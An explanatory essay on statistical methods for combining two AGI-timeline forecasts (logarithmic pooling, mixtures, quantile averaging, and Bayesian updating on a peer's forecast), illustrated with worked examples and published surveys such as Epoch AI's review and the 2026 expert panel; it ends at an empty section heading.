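In the original pair both forecasters are equally sure of themselves, so the pooled medians fall halfway between theirs on the log scale. In the unequal pair, the early forecaster's standard deviation is half the late forecaster's. Both forecasts still go into the formula with a weight of one half, but the narrower one has a steeper parabola, and this pulls the peak of the average towards it. The steepness is proportional to one over the variance. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the logarithms of the two medians, the logarithm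 of the pool's median is

(μ₁/σ₁² + μ₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Halving a forecast's standard deviation therefore quadruples its weight. The early forecast gets 80% of the weight and the late forecast 20%, and the median is 4.0 years, at the end of 2030.

The mixture favours the confident forecaster less strongly. Its median is the date by which the two forecasts' probabilities of AGI add up to 100%. For two bell curves, that date lies as many standard deviations above one centre as below the other, so each centre's weight in the median is inversely proportional to its standard deviation. The early forecast gets two thirds of that weight, which puts the median at 4.8 years. Pooling the odds year by year gives the same median. If the forecasters averaged their median dates instead, their confidence would make no difference.

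| Rule, for the unequal pair | Pull of early to late | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic pool | 4 to 1 | 4.0 years |
| Pooled odds, year by year | 2 to 1 | 4.8 years |
| Mixture | 2 to 1 | 4.8 years |
| Averaging the dates in log-years | 1 to 1 | 6.0 years |
| Averaging the dates in calendar years | 1 to 1 | 7.5 years |

The late forecaster concedes a lot by agreeing to the logarithmic pool. He thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives after 2038. That chance falls to 25% under the mixture, 5% under the year-by-year pool and 4% under the logarithmic pool. The logarithmic pool's 80% interval, 1.8 to 8.9 years, ends about three years before his median.

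Weighting by one over the variance is standard practice for combining independent measurements with known errors. If one thermometer is accurate to half a degree and another to one degree, the first should get four times the weight. But nobody has tested AGI forecasters that way, and each forecaster's standard deviation is self-reported. Suppose the early forecaster is overconfident and should have given a standard deviation of 1. The pooled median should then have been 6 years, so the logarithmic pool is two years too early, and the other two rules in the table that use the spread are 1.2 years too early. Two peers who agreed to equal weights because neither could show better judgment may not have meant to give more influence to whoever reported more confidence.

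### Epoch AI's review of timeline forecasts

In early 2023 Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published a review that used both linear and odds-based pooling. It divided existing forecasts into five based on explicit models and five based on judgment. Eight staff members weighted the forecasts in each group, and Epoch averaged their weights.

Among the judgment-based forecasts, Epoch gave the most weight to Samotsvety (2023), a team with strong results in forecasting contests. It also included the forecasting platform Metaculus, Ajeya Cotra's personal forecast, Holden Karnofsky's forecast, and the 2022 survey of AI researchers. Epoch combined these forecasts using a weighted geometric mean of the odds. The last row below shows the result of averaging the probabilities instead, with the same weights.

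| Forecast | Weight | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 28% | 60% | 89% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 29% | 63% | 83% |
| Cotra | 0.17 | 15% | 60% | 97% |
| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 24% | 44% | 67% |
| 2022 survey | 0.08 | 12% | 40% | 74% |
| Pooled odds, as published | | 25% | 57% | 88% |
| Averaged probabilities | | 24% | 57% | 85% |

The published median was 2045. The choice of rule hardly mattered, because few of the probabilities were extreme. The three-point gap in 2100 is largely due to Cotra's 97%, or odds of 32 to 1.

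Epoch combined the models' forecasts by averaging their probabilities. It gave half the weight to Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates the computing power needed for AI from the human brain and from evolution. It gave another 28% to Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", which rely mainly on how long researchers have tried to build such AI without success. The average had a median of 2089 and didn't reach 90% until 3022. Epoch warned that this result depended heavily on the weights and even more on the method of combining the forecasts. With the review's rounded figures for 2050, averaging gives 29% and pooling the odds gives 24%.

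Epoch used different rules to combine models and judgment-based forecasts. Each model starts from different assumptions, so Epoch applied the law of total probability, weighting each model by the chance that its assumptions are right. The judgment-based forecasts already took into account everything their makers knew, so Epoch thought it made more sense to follow what it called forecasting best practices and pooled the odds. By that standard, the early and late forecasters' odds should be pooled too. But Epoch got its weights for the judgment-based forecasts by asking its staff how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated on this problem. Probabilities of that kind are how one would weight a mixture, and Epoch used them as exponents on the odds.

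Epoch also recomputed Samotsvety's combined forecast, and in this case how the data were prepared mattered far more than the rule for combining them. Eight Samotsvety members had given probabilities that a system able to pass a very demanding Turing test would exist by certain dates. Samotsvety published both kinds of average. Epoch first fitted a gamma distribution to each member's answers and then pooled the odds of the fitted curves.

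| Samotsvety's eight forecasts | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 31% | 63% | 81% |
| Pooled odds | 30% | 63% | 82% |
| Pooled odds of fitted curves | 28% | 60% | 89% |

Fitting the curves moved the figure for 2100 by seven points, compared with one point for changing the rule. Two of the eight forecasters thought AGI had only an 80–90% chance of ever arriving, because some other catastrophe might come first. A gamma distribution always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent that opinion. Those two forecasters also had no 90% date to give, so Samotsvety's average 90% date of 2164 covers only the other six. The pooled curve, by contrast, reached 90% in 2104.

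Epoch AI's *The future of AI* lists ten of its pieces on the subject from November 2025 to July 2026, and none is a new edition of the review. The forecasts in the review are long out of date. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, most of the people it follows moved their forecasts earlier between 2023 and 2025. Several then moved them later, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again.

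### One forecaster's zero

If either forecaster gives an outcome zero probability, the product of the two probabilities is zero, and so is the pooled probability. One forecaster who rules out AGI before 2030 would therefore rule it out for the pair, however confident the other is. Neyman's definition of the logarithmic pool avoids this problem by requiring every forecaster to give every outcome a nonzero probability.

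Few forecasters would give an outcome zero probability outright, but the curve used to describe their forecast may imply it. Suppose one forecaster gives a 15% chance that AGI never arrives, and the other's forecast is a lognormal, which assigns no probability to "never". Both versions of pooling then give "never" a probability of zero, even though the second forecaster may have had no opinion on the matter and simply picked a convenient curve.

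There are simple remedies when the group is large. Samotsvety (2022) dropped the most extreme AI forecast at each end and then pooled the odds of the rest. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* takes the median forecast, partly because the result is the same for probabilities and years. Neither method helps with two forecasters. Dropping the highest and lowest forecasts leaves none, and the median of two numbers is usually defined as their midpoint, so one still has to decide what to average.

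Two forecasters could instead agree on a lowest permitted probability, but the pooled probability then depends on the minimum they choose. If the late forecaster gives AGI no chance by the end of 2027 and the early forecaster gives it 14%, a minimum of 1% produces a pooled probability of 4%, while a minimum of 0.1% produces about 1%.

One can also defend the veto. If a calibrated forecaster says that something has no chance of happening, it doesn't happen, so the other forecaster should give way. Neyman and Roughgarden looked for a method that learns from results how much weight each expert should have in a logarithmic pool. They showed that without calibration, no method can guarantee to do nearly as well as the best fixed weights, because an expert could give a tiny probability to something that then happens, and the loss would be too large to recover from. They found a method that works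 with calibrated experts, and it still works if no expert understates a probability by more than some fixed factor.

Nobody can yet check whether AGI forecasters meet even that weaker condition for AGI itself, but related forecasts give some reason for doubt. For example, the AI Futures Project's earlier distributions gave a very low probability to the speed-up in AI progress that the group later believed had happened. One such miss doesn't prove poor calibration, but it is a reason not to let one forecaster's very low probability determine the combined forecast.

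### Most of the probability in the middle

Pooling the odds year by year raises the probability of the middle period from 42% to 54% in the original pair. In the narrow pair, it even makes likely a period that both forecasters thought unlikely.

| Narrow pair | By the end of 2030 | 2031–2035 | After 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecast | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| Late forecast | 1% | 27% | 72% |
| Mixture | 37% | 27% | 37% |
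| Logarithmic pool | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Pooled odds, year by year | 16% | 68% | 16% |

Both forecasters give the years 2031–2035 a 27% chance, and pooling more than doubles it.

Neyman gives an example in which such a result is desirable. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing and reports 0.04% for that bed and 49.98% for each of the others. A second expert looks under the second bed, also sees nothing and reports the corresponding numbers. Taken together, their reports imply that the monster is almost certainly under the third bed. The logarithmic pool gives that bed 94.6%, but the average leaves it at 49.98%.

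For the narrow pair, the early forecaster has in effect ruled out the years after 2035 and the late forecaster the years before 2031. If both have good evidence, only the middle years are left, and pooling is right to favour them. For example, the early forecaster might have seen how fast AI companies are automating their own research, while the late forecaster knows of a chip shortage that will last until 2031. In the bed example, a monster under the third bed explains both reports. But two AGI forecasters may be dismissing each other's dates because they disagree about how AI research works. If the early forecaster is right about that, the late forecaster's 1% for the years before 2031 is a mistake, and pooling makes the probability of those years too low.

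The amount of rescaling needed gives some indication of how much the two forecasts conflict. Before rescaling, the geometric mean of the two densities has an area of 1 if the forecasts are identical and close to 0 if they hardly overlap. The area is 0.79 for the original pair and 0.38 for the narrow pair. The logarithmic pool therefore has to scale up the narrow pair's geometric mean by a factor of 2.6, and most of its area lies in years that both forecasters considered unlikely.

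## The case for averaging the dates

If one person says AGI will arrive at the end of 2029 and another says the end of 2038, the obvious compromise is the middle of 2034. Neither of them has to mention a probability. The same step works for whole forecasts if the two repeat it at every level of cumulative probability. They average their 10% dates, then their 20% dates, their medians and so on, and join up the results. If Q(p) is the number of years a forecaster needs to reach a cumulative probability of p, the combined forecast is

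Q(p) = ½ Q_early(p) + ½ Q_late(p)

Busetti (2017), in *Quantile Aggregation of Density Forecasts*, traces the method to S. B. Vincent in 1912, hence the name Vincentization.

| Cumulative probability | Early forecast | Late forecast | Averaged dates | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 years | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |
| 25% | 1.5 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 12.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
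| 75% | 5.9 | 23.6 | 14.7 | 14.0 |
| 90% | 10.8 | 43.2 | 27.0 | 29 |

For the worked pair, averaging the dates gives a median of 7.5 years and an 80% interval of 2.1–27 years, or early 2029 to the end of 2053. The interval is 25 years wide, halfway between the early forecaster's 10 years and the late forecaster's 40.

Averaging dates is also more practical, because forecasters often publish only a few dates, as Lifland did in December 2025 with his 10%, 50% and 90% points. Two people can average these dates directly, but to average their probabilities they would first have to guess the curves between the dates.

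### Averaging across instead of up

On a chart of both cumulative curves, with years on the horizontal axis and probability on the vertical, the mixture is the midpoint between the curves along a vertical line at any given year. At the end of 2029 the curves are at 50% and 8%, so the mixture is at 29%. Averaging the dates instead takes the midpoint along a horizontal line at a given probability. The curves reach 50% at 3 and 12 years, so the average is 7.5 years.

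*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) shows that averaging the dates gives the same mean as averaging the probabilities, but always a lower variance. For the worked pair, both means are 12.4 years, in 2039. The standard deviation is 16.2 years for the averaged dates and 20.3 years for the averaged probabilities.

To see why, pick a level of cumulative probability at random and look up both forecasters' dates for it. Taking the midpoint of the two dates, over and over, produces the date-averaged forecast. Tossing a coin to choose one of them produces the mixture. The coin is fair, so it leaves the mean alone, but it throws the result half the gap to one side or the other each time. Therefore

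variance of the mixture = variance of the averaged dates + average of (gap between the two dates)² / 4

The two forecasts in the worked example differ by ln 4 in log-years at every probability level, so the last term is 0.48, which is all the variance that their disagreement added to the mixture.

Averaging the dates removes that term. Cooke (2022) points out in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that the spread of the result doesn't depend on how far apart the forecasts are. If two people's forecasts are bell curves with standard deviations of five years, averaging their dates gives a bell curve with the same standard deviation, whether the centres are one year apart or fifty.

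Averaging the dates gives a narrower forecast than a mixture does, which can be useful. *A framework for probabilistic weather forecast post-processing across models and lead times* (2020) combines several weather models after calibrating each one. It averages their quantiles because a mixture would add the differences between the models to a spread that was already about right. But Fakoor, Kim and colleagues note in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) that a narrower forecast is an improvement only if it is still calibrated. If two overconfident AGI forecasters average their dates, the combined forecast will be about as narrow as their individual ones. In tests on real forecasts in other fields, averaging quantiles has sometimes done better than a mixture and sometimes worse.

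Fakoor and colleagues also explain why averaging the dates keeps the shape of the original forecasts. If both forecasts are bell curves, the result is also a bell curve, with one peak no matter how far apart the two forecasts are. For the narrow pair of forecasts, averaging the dates raises the chance that AGI arrives in 2031–2035 from 27% to 54%.

Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, propose averaging along a line angled between horizontal and vertical. In their example of two bell curves three standard deviations apart, the combined forecast has a second peak only when the line is within about five degrees of vertical. They would choose the angle that did best in the past, which AGI forecasters can't do.

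Cooke thinks averaging dates is right for interpolating between forecasts and wrong for combining them. In his example, experts estimate how widely a plume of pollution will have spread 10 km and 20 km downwind, and their estimates are used to get a figure for 15 km. That figure should lie between the two, but a mixture of them could be more uncertain than the 20 km estimate, which makes no sense. The nearest equivalent in AI forecasting would be using forecasts for an Automated Coder and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI to get a rough one for the Superhuman AI Researcher, which comes between them. But when two peers disagree about a single milestone, the true date needn't lie between their medians.

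### Years or log-years

The rule so far uses 7.5 years as the midpoint between 3 and 12 years. This makes the early forecaster's wait two and a half times as long but shortens the late forecaster's by only a little more than a third. Averaging log-years instead gives 6 years, which doubles the early forecaster's wait and halves the late forecaster's. The 80% interval becomes 1.7–21.6 years.

The logarithmic pool gives exactly the same result, because the two forecasts are equally wide. The two methods give different results when the widths differ. In the unequal pair, the standard deviation in log-years is 0.63 for the logarithmic pool, 0.75 for averaged log-years and 1.05 for the mixture. This is consistent with Busetti's finding that the properties of averaged quantiles lie between those of the other two methods.

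If the forecasters agree on how much work remains before AGI and disagree only about how fast it is going, they might average their speeds instead. One expects a third of the work to be done each year and the other a twelfth, so the average is five twenty-fourths, which gives a median of 4.8 years. Three people can therefore "average the dates" of the same two forecasts and get late 2031, the end of 2032 or the middle of 2034, depending on whether they average speeds, log-years or years. The mixture and both kinds of odds pooling avoid this problem because they give the same forecast whether one measures time in years, log-years or anything else.

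Even the result about equal means holds only on the scale used for averaging. Averaging log-years preserves the mean of the log-years but lowers the mean wait in ordinary years from 12.4 to 9.9.

Samotsvety published both the ordinary and the geometric mean of its members' 2023 forecasts, and the two were almost identical. Both medians were 2041, and the 90% dates were 2164 and 2163 respectively. The geometric mean made little difference because Samotsvety applied it to calendar years, which are close in proportional terms; 2250 is only 8% more than 2075. In the online discussion of the forecasts, one reader argued for averaging the waits from the present instead. The reader suggested that a forecaster is about as likely to be wrong by a factor of two in one direction as in the other, which justifies a geometric mean of the waits. Counting from 2022, this method gives a median of 2040, only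 a year earlier, and a 90% date of 2143, about two decades earlier.

The reader's argument seems right for AGI. Someone who expects a wait of 12 years can easily be ten years too late, while someone who expects a wait of 3 years can be at most three years too late. Averaging in log-years also limits the influence of the far tail. If the late forecaster moved his 90% date from 43 years to 430, averaging in calendar years would move the combined 90% date from 27 years to 220, while averaging in log-years would move it from 22 to 68. The mixture's 90% date would stay at 29 years, provided he didn't change his earlier dates.

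However, a log scale needs a starting point, and the present keeps moving. Suppose that at the end of 2028 the two forecasters still give the ends of 2029 and 2038 as their medians. Their waits will then be 1 and 10 years, and the geometric mean will put the compromise in early 2032, ten months earlier than before, even though neither forecaster has changed their median.

### Forecasts that allow for "never"

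Suppose the late forecaster now thinks there is a 15% chance that AGI never arrives, and keeps his old curve for the other 85%. His median moves from 12 years to 15, and his 80% date is 57 years away. But his cumulative probability never reaches 90%, so he has no 90% date to average with the early forecaster's 10.8 years.

As the level approaches 85%, his dates go to infinity, and so does the average, whether it is taken in years or log-years. The combined forecast therefore levels off at 85% too, giving "never" a 15% chance even though the other forecaster gave it none. The mixture gives "never" 7.5% and reaches 90% after about 58 years. Pooling the odds gives "never" zero because one forecaster rules it out, while averaging the dates gives it the highest probability that either forecaster does.

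Samotsvety's average 90% date covers only six of its eight members because the other two allowed for "never". Those two had the earliest medians in the group, 2034 and 2035, so the average 90% date leaves out the most bullish members, who are counted in the average median. A mixture of the forecasts could have included all eight. If those two forecasts stopped at 85% and the rest eventually reached 100%, the average would still climb to 96%.

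Very distant dates cause nearly as much trouble as missing ones. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, people who named a year for a 50% chance of full automation of labour gave a median answer of 70 years. AI Impacts reports a mean of 784,000 years, inflated by a few enormous answers. Its analyst, Tom Adamczewski, combined the years by taking the median because he could not get any other method to work.

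Taylor and Meng point out a milder version of the difficulty. If a forecaster gives no probability to some stretch of years, perhaps because they expect a moratorium, the cumulative curve is flat there, and every date in that stretch has the same cumulative probability. The forecasters can agree to use the earliest of these dates. No such convention helps when a forecaster gives some probability to "never", because the flat stretch then has no end.

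One remedy is to separate whether AGI arrives from when. The two forecasters would average their chances of "never", which gives 7.5%, and then average their dates assuming AGI does arrive. Averaging in calendar years gives an overall median of 8.3 years. This is workable, but equal weight in the second step is questionable. The early forecaster was sure AGI would arrive and the late one wasn't, so its arrival would be some evidence for the early forecaster. Someone who began by weighting them equally should then give the early forecaster 54% and the late one 46%.

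### The 2026 expert panel

The largest recent survey with this kind of AGI question is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), with answers collected from 20 April to 11 May. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, industry staff, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests). The institute asked them for the chance that more than half the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and for the year this will happen if it does.

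AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The AGI date is when the panel recognizes such a system, which could be after a company first builds one.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median date of 2047.

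These dates may be too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had predicted much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. In the same 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. An Anthropic model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

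In the panel's first three waves, each expert gave 25%, 50% and 75% points for a quantity, and the institute's headline figures were the medians of the experts' answers at each level (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). If the 2026 survey followed the same practice, 2039 is the median of the experts' 25% dates and 2065 is the median of their 75% dates. That is date averaging with a median in place of a mean, and it also leaves out most of the disagreement between experts. The gap from 2039 to 2065 would reflect how unsure a typical expert is, and a mixture of all the experts' forecasts would probably be wider. In the mixtures Murphy and colleagues built for the early waves, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation.

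A reader who remembers only "2050" will also miss the 20% chance that the panel doesn't recognize AGI this century. Multiplying the conditional figures by 80% puts it back:

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, which is midway between the figures for 2050 and 2065. Linear interpolation puts this at around 2057. The overall probability does not reach 90% before 2100.

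This calculation combines the panel's medians as if one person held them all, and perhaps nobody does. For example, three experts might give AGI a 100%, 80% and 50% chance of arriving before 2100, with conditional medians of 2070, 2035 and 2050 respectively. The panel's medians would be 80% and 2050, as in the survey. But the first expert's overall median would be 2070, the second's would probably be in the early 2040s, and the third wouldn't reach 50% until 2100. The median of these dates is 2070, more than a decade later than the panel's medians seemed to imply.

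## The case for treating the other forecast as new evidence

Two people start at 50% on a claim, look into it separately, and end up at 90% and 80%. The first has found evidence worth odds of 9 to 1, and the second has found different evidence worth 4 to 1. Someone with both would be at 36 to 1, or about 97%. The person at 90% should therefore become more confident on hearing 80%, because someone who looked elsewhere also found the claim likely. Averaging their probabilities or odds would instead make that person less confident, since any average lies between 80% and 90%.

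Pooling the odds has this problem as much as averaging the probabilities does. Neyman shows that pooling the odds averages the strength of the forecasters' evidence, then asks whether they shouldn't add their evidence instead.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, call the effect synergy. They borrow an example from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% sure of a dosage and asks an equally qualified colleague, who turns out to be 96% sure. This ought to reassure the doctor, but splitting the difference lowers the doctor's confidence to 96.5%. On their view, a peer's opinion is evidence like any other, and the way to use it is Bayes' rule:

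new odds = own odds × P(peer reports q | claim true) / P(peer reports q | claim false)

They consider this the correct method and treat every simpler rule, including averaging and their own, as a shortcut.

### Multiplying the odds

Few people could do the full calculation, because they would need to know in advance how likely a peer is to report each possible probability, both if the claim is true and if it is false. With two claims and two peers who report in steps of 10%, there are already more than 300,000 combinations.

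The shortcut that Easwaran and colleagues propose assumes that the peer is reliable in a particular way. If the claim is true, the chance that the peer reports a probability of q is proportional to q, and if it is false, to 1 − q. A report of 80% is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so it multiplies the listener's odds by four. In general,

combined odds = p/(1 − p) × q/(1 − q)

Multiplying the odds puts the two doctors at 99.8%. It puts two friends who are each 60% sure that Montevideo is the capital of Uruguay at 69%, although any average would leave them at 60%. The result is the same whichever person holds which opinion. Easwaran and colleagues think this symmetry is the essence of the equal-weight view, so by their account multiplying the odds fits that view as well as averaging does.

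Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, set out what has to be true for the formula to be exact. Both people must be calibrated, they must have started from the same probability, and their evidence must be independent once one knows whether the claim is true. The simple formula also requires that the starting probability was 50%. Otherwise both sets of odds include the starting odds, and one copy has to come out:

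combined odds = (first person's odds × second person's odds) / starting odds

For example, it is sunny in Southern California about 80% of the time. If two friends both forecast an 80% chance of sun, neither has told the other anything new. Multiplying their odds of 4 to 1 gives 16 to 1, or 94%, but dividing by the starting odds of 4 to 1 brings them back to 80%.

### From one claim to a whole timeline

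Multiplying the odds separately for each date would give wrong answers for AGI. The early forecaster gives arrival by the end of 2029 a 50% chance, which the simple formula treats as no evidence, so the combined answer is the late forecaster's 8%. This assumes that people started at 50% for every date, but nobody could have started at 50% for 2029, 2038 and every other date at once.

Easwaran and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a birthday. In their example, you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice tells you it is either April 8th or April 9th, with a 50% chance of each. If you consider only whether it is April 8th, updating on her 50% leaves your probability at 1 in 365. To avoid this, you have to combine her probabilities with yours for all 365 days at once.

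For a timeline, this means combining the densities. Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022), in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*, give the rule for people who share a prior, the distribution they held before seeing their evidence:

f(t) = c × f_early(t) × f_late(t) / f_prior(t)

where c rescales the result so that it sums to one. By Bayes' rule, each forecaster's density is the prior multiplied by the effect of that forecaster's evidence. The product of the two densities therefore contains each person's evidence once and the prior twice, and the division removes the extra copy. *Updating on the evidence of others* illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. One person's flips included 5 heads and another's 15, out of 40 flips in all. Multiplying their curves recovers the opinion of someone who saw all 40 flips, and averaging the curves does not.

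The simplest prior for the worked pair is flat in log-years, which makes a wait of one to two years as likely as a wait of ten to twenty. Each forecast is then a bell curve with a variance of 1. Multiplying the two curves gives another bell curve, and the reciprocals of their variances add up to 2, so the combined variance is one half and the standard deviation is 0.71. The median is 6 years, as it was for the logarithmic pool, but the 80% interval shrinks to 2.4–14.9 years. The upper end of that interval is six times the lower end, compared with 13 times for either original forecast.

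Both forecasters gave a 42% chance that AGI would arrive in 2030–2038, and the combined forecast raises this to 67%. For the narrow pair of forecasts, the chance of arrival in 2031–2035 rises from 27% to 75%.

There is reason to be suspicious of the second result. If two forecasters have independent evidence and are as accurate as the narrow pair claim to be, their medians will differ by a factor of four or more only about 5% of the time. For the original pair, a gap that large would occur about a third of the time. The formula narrows the forecast by the same proportion however far apart the medians are, even when the gap suggests that at least one forecaster is overconfident.

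### What the forecasters believed beforehand

A flat prior in log-years is convenient, but other starting points give other answers for the same two forecasts.

| Shared prior | Combined median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Flat in log-years | 6.0 years | 2.4–14.9 years |
| Lognormal, median 30 years, standard deviation 2 | 4.8 years | 1.8–12.6 years |
| Flat in calendar years | 3.6 years | 1.5–9.0 years |
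| The early forecast itself | 12.0 years | 3.3–43 years |

The prior in the second row is very broad, with an 80% interval from about 2 years to almost 400. If both forecasters started there, they have both since found reasons to expect AGI sooner. Combining their reasons makes the median earlier than 6 years. Agreement would also lead to an earlier date, since two forecasters who had both moved from 30 years to 12 would have a combined median of 10.5.

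A prior that is flat in calendar years makes AGI as likely to arrive in the 2530s as in the 2030s. A forecaster who started with that prior and now has a median of 3 or 12 years from now must have seen overwhelming evidence for an early date. Combining the two forecasts counts both forecasters' evidence.

In the last row, the early forecast cancels out and only the late one remains. Easwaran and colleagues describe a case where this makes sense, in which two people share everything they know and agree on a forecast, and then only one of them learns more. The other should adopt that person's new forecast. Treating someone's opinion as evidence can therefore mean deferring to them completely, if they know everything you know and more.

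AGI forecasters rarely publish what they would have believed without their evidence. The "semi-informative priors" in Epoch AI's review are close to a published starting point, but two forecasters need not share it.

If their priors differ, the two forecasters may still disagree after conditioning on each other's forecasts. Suppose the early forecaster's prior had a median of 10 years and the late forecaster's a median of 60, both with a standard deviation of 2. To isolate the other's evidence, each should divide the other's forecast density by the other's prior, then multiply their own forecast by the result. The early forecaster then arrives at 4.3 years and the late forecaster at 5.6. Both have used all the evidence correctly, so the remaining disagreement comes from their priors.

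### Evidence that both forecasters already have

Timeline forecasters read largely the same papers, benchmark results and company reports. If two of them moved their forecasts earlier because of METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, multiplying the forecasts would count that estimate twice. According to *Change My View?* (2026), Thomas Kelly makes the general objection that people who already have the evidence behind a peer's judgment may count that evidence twice if they treat the judgment as further evidence.

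The error grows quickly with the size of the group. Suppose several people hold the late forecast because they all read the same report, so that together they know only what is in it. Multiplying two copies of the forecast narrows the 80% interval from 3.3–43 years to 4.8–29.7, and multiplying ten narrows it to 8–18. With 1,714 copies, one for each person who answered the AGI question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the interval would extend less than five months either side of 12 years.

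One remedy is to treat the shared evidence as part of the prior. Easwaran and colleagues suggest dividing by the distribution the peers would agree on from their common knowledge. For two AGI forecasters, that is the forecast both would make if they knew only what they have both read.

This changes the median as well as the width. Suppose the shared evidence alone would support a lognormal forecast with a variance of 2, so that it supplies half of each forecaster's information. If its median is 6 years, the combined median stays at 6. If its median is 12, the combined median drops to 4.8 years, and if its median is 3, the combined median rises to 7.6. The combined median moves away from the shared evidence because simple multiplication counts that evidence twice, and correcting for this reduces its influence. If the shared evidence points to 12 years, for example, the late forecaster's private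 evidence has only confirmed it, while the early forecaster must have private evidence strong enough to bring the median down to 3.

A cruder remedy is to raise each forecast to a power below one before multiplying. Easwaran and colleagues give the example of a person at 80% who meets two peers who each started at 60% and moved to 69% after sharing their opinions with each other. Multiplying all three current odds gives 95%, which double counts the peers' opinions because each peer's 69% already includes the other's. Raising each peer's odds to the power of one half gives 90%, the same result as multiplying the three original odds. AGI forecasters also read and respond to each other's work, so this double counting would happen even if they had begun with separate evidence.

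When two forecasters have the same evidence, giving each forecast a weight of one half produces the logarithmic pool. Tammet and colleagues list this as a case where logarithmic pooling is exact, because two reports of the same evidence should count as one. In the worked example, the 80% interval is then 1.7–21.6 years, compared with 2.4–14.9 years if none of the evidence overlaps. Nobody seems to have measured how much evidence AGI forecasters share. Some have private information, but so much of their evidence is public that multiplying their forecasts at full weight is hard to defend.

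However, shared evidence does not always rule out multiplying. In another of Christensen's examples, two friends divide the same restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45 a person. They have the same evidence but make arithmetic mistakes independently, so if both had got $43, each would have good reason to be more confident.

AGI forecasts are only partly like this. Two people can make independent mistakes in reading the evidence, but even a perfect reading would leave the date uncertain. Easwaran and colleagues discuss a coin that two people know to be either fair or biased 2 to 1 towards heads. If each gives heads a 60% chance, multiplying their odds gives 69%, which is impossible because the chance cannot exceed two thirds. They should instead combine their opinions about which coin it is, which brings the chance of heads to 63%.

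Some of the uncertainty about AGI also comes from events that haven't happened yet, such as a war or a chip shortage, and a second forecast based on today's evidence can't remove it. Suppose that half of each forecaster's variance comes from such events and the other half from independent errors of judgment. Combining the forecasts halves only the variance from errors, so the total variance falls from 1 to 0.75. The 80% interval for the pair in the worked example is then 2.0–18.2 years.

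Tammet and colleagues also simulated the loss from using the wrong rule on yes-or-no questions with two sources, measured in bits per question. A forecaster who bets at even odds and loses 0.1 bits each time will have half as much money after ten bets as one who knew the true probabilities.

| How the two reports arise | Averaged probabilities | Pooled odds | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent evidence, reported accurately | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 |
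| Independent evidence, both overconfident | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 |
| Each report describes a different case, and only one case applies | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 |

In the last row, multiplying the odds is worse than answering 50% every time, because even perfect probabilities score only 0.060 bits better than that. The overconfident sources in the second row report log odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. Pooling the odds halves each source's log odds before adding them, which happens to correct the overconfidence exactly. Pooling is the least risky choice for someone who doesn't know which of these three situations applies, although a different choice of situations could change that.

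### Pooling the evidence first

The overlap would matter much less if forecasters combined their evidence instead of their conclusions. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, call this the evidence-first method. In their example, Ahmed has seen 100 tosses of a coin, 30 of them heads, and Beatrice has seen 10 tosses, 3 of them heads. Both put the chance of heads on the next toss at 30%. The group first combines their tosses, counting any toss they both saw only once. If they saw none of the same tosses, the total is 33 heads in 110. The group then works out a probability distribution from the combined evidence and each person's prior.

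Averaging gives 30% in every case, but it doesn't show how firmly the group should hold that opinion. Babic and colleagues call this firmness resilience. After ten more heads in a row, the proportion of heads would be 36% for Ahmed and 65% for Beatrice. Two people with identical AGI forecasts could also differ in resilience, and might revise their forecasts by very different amounts after a year of slow progress.

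To use the method, two timeline forecasters would first list everything that each of their forecasts depends on. They would count each shared item only once, so METR's estimate would be one piece of evidence however many people had cited it. They would also have to state their priors and agree on how much more likely each item is if AGI arrives in, say, 2029 instead of 2038. They would then no longer need each other's probabilities.

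A speed-up in AI research is harder to interpret than coin tosses, which are easy to count and have an agreed meaning. The forecasters may disagree about how to convert that speed-up into a probability for 2029, and some of the evidence may be confidential. Babic and colleagues accept that their method doesn't provide a way to combine two analysts' predictions when nobody knows what evidence they are based on, but they think it can still serve as a standard for judging which combinations are reasonable. The method gives the same answer as multiplying the odds if the evidence is independent and the prior is uniform.

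### When Bayesian updating comes close to averaging

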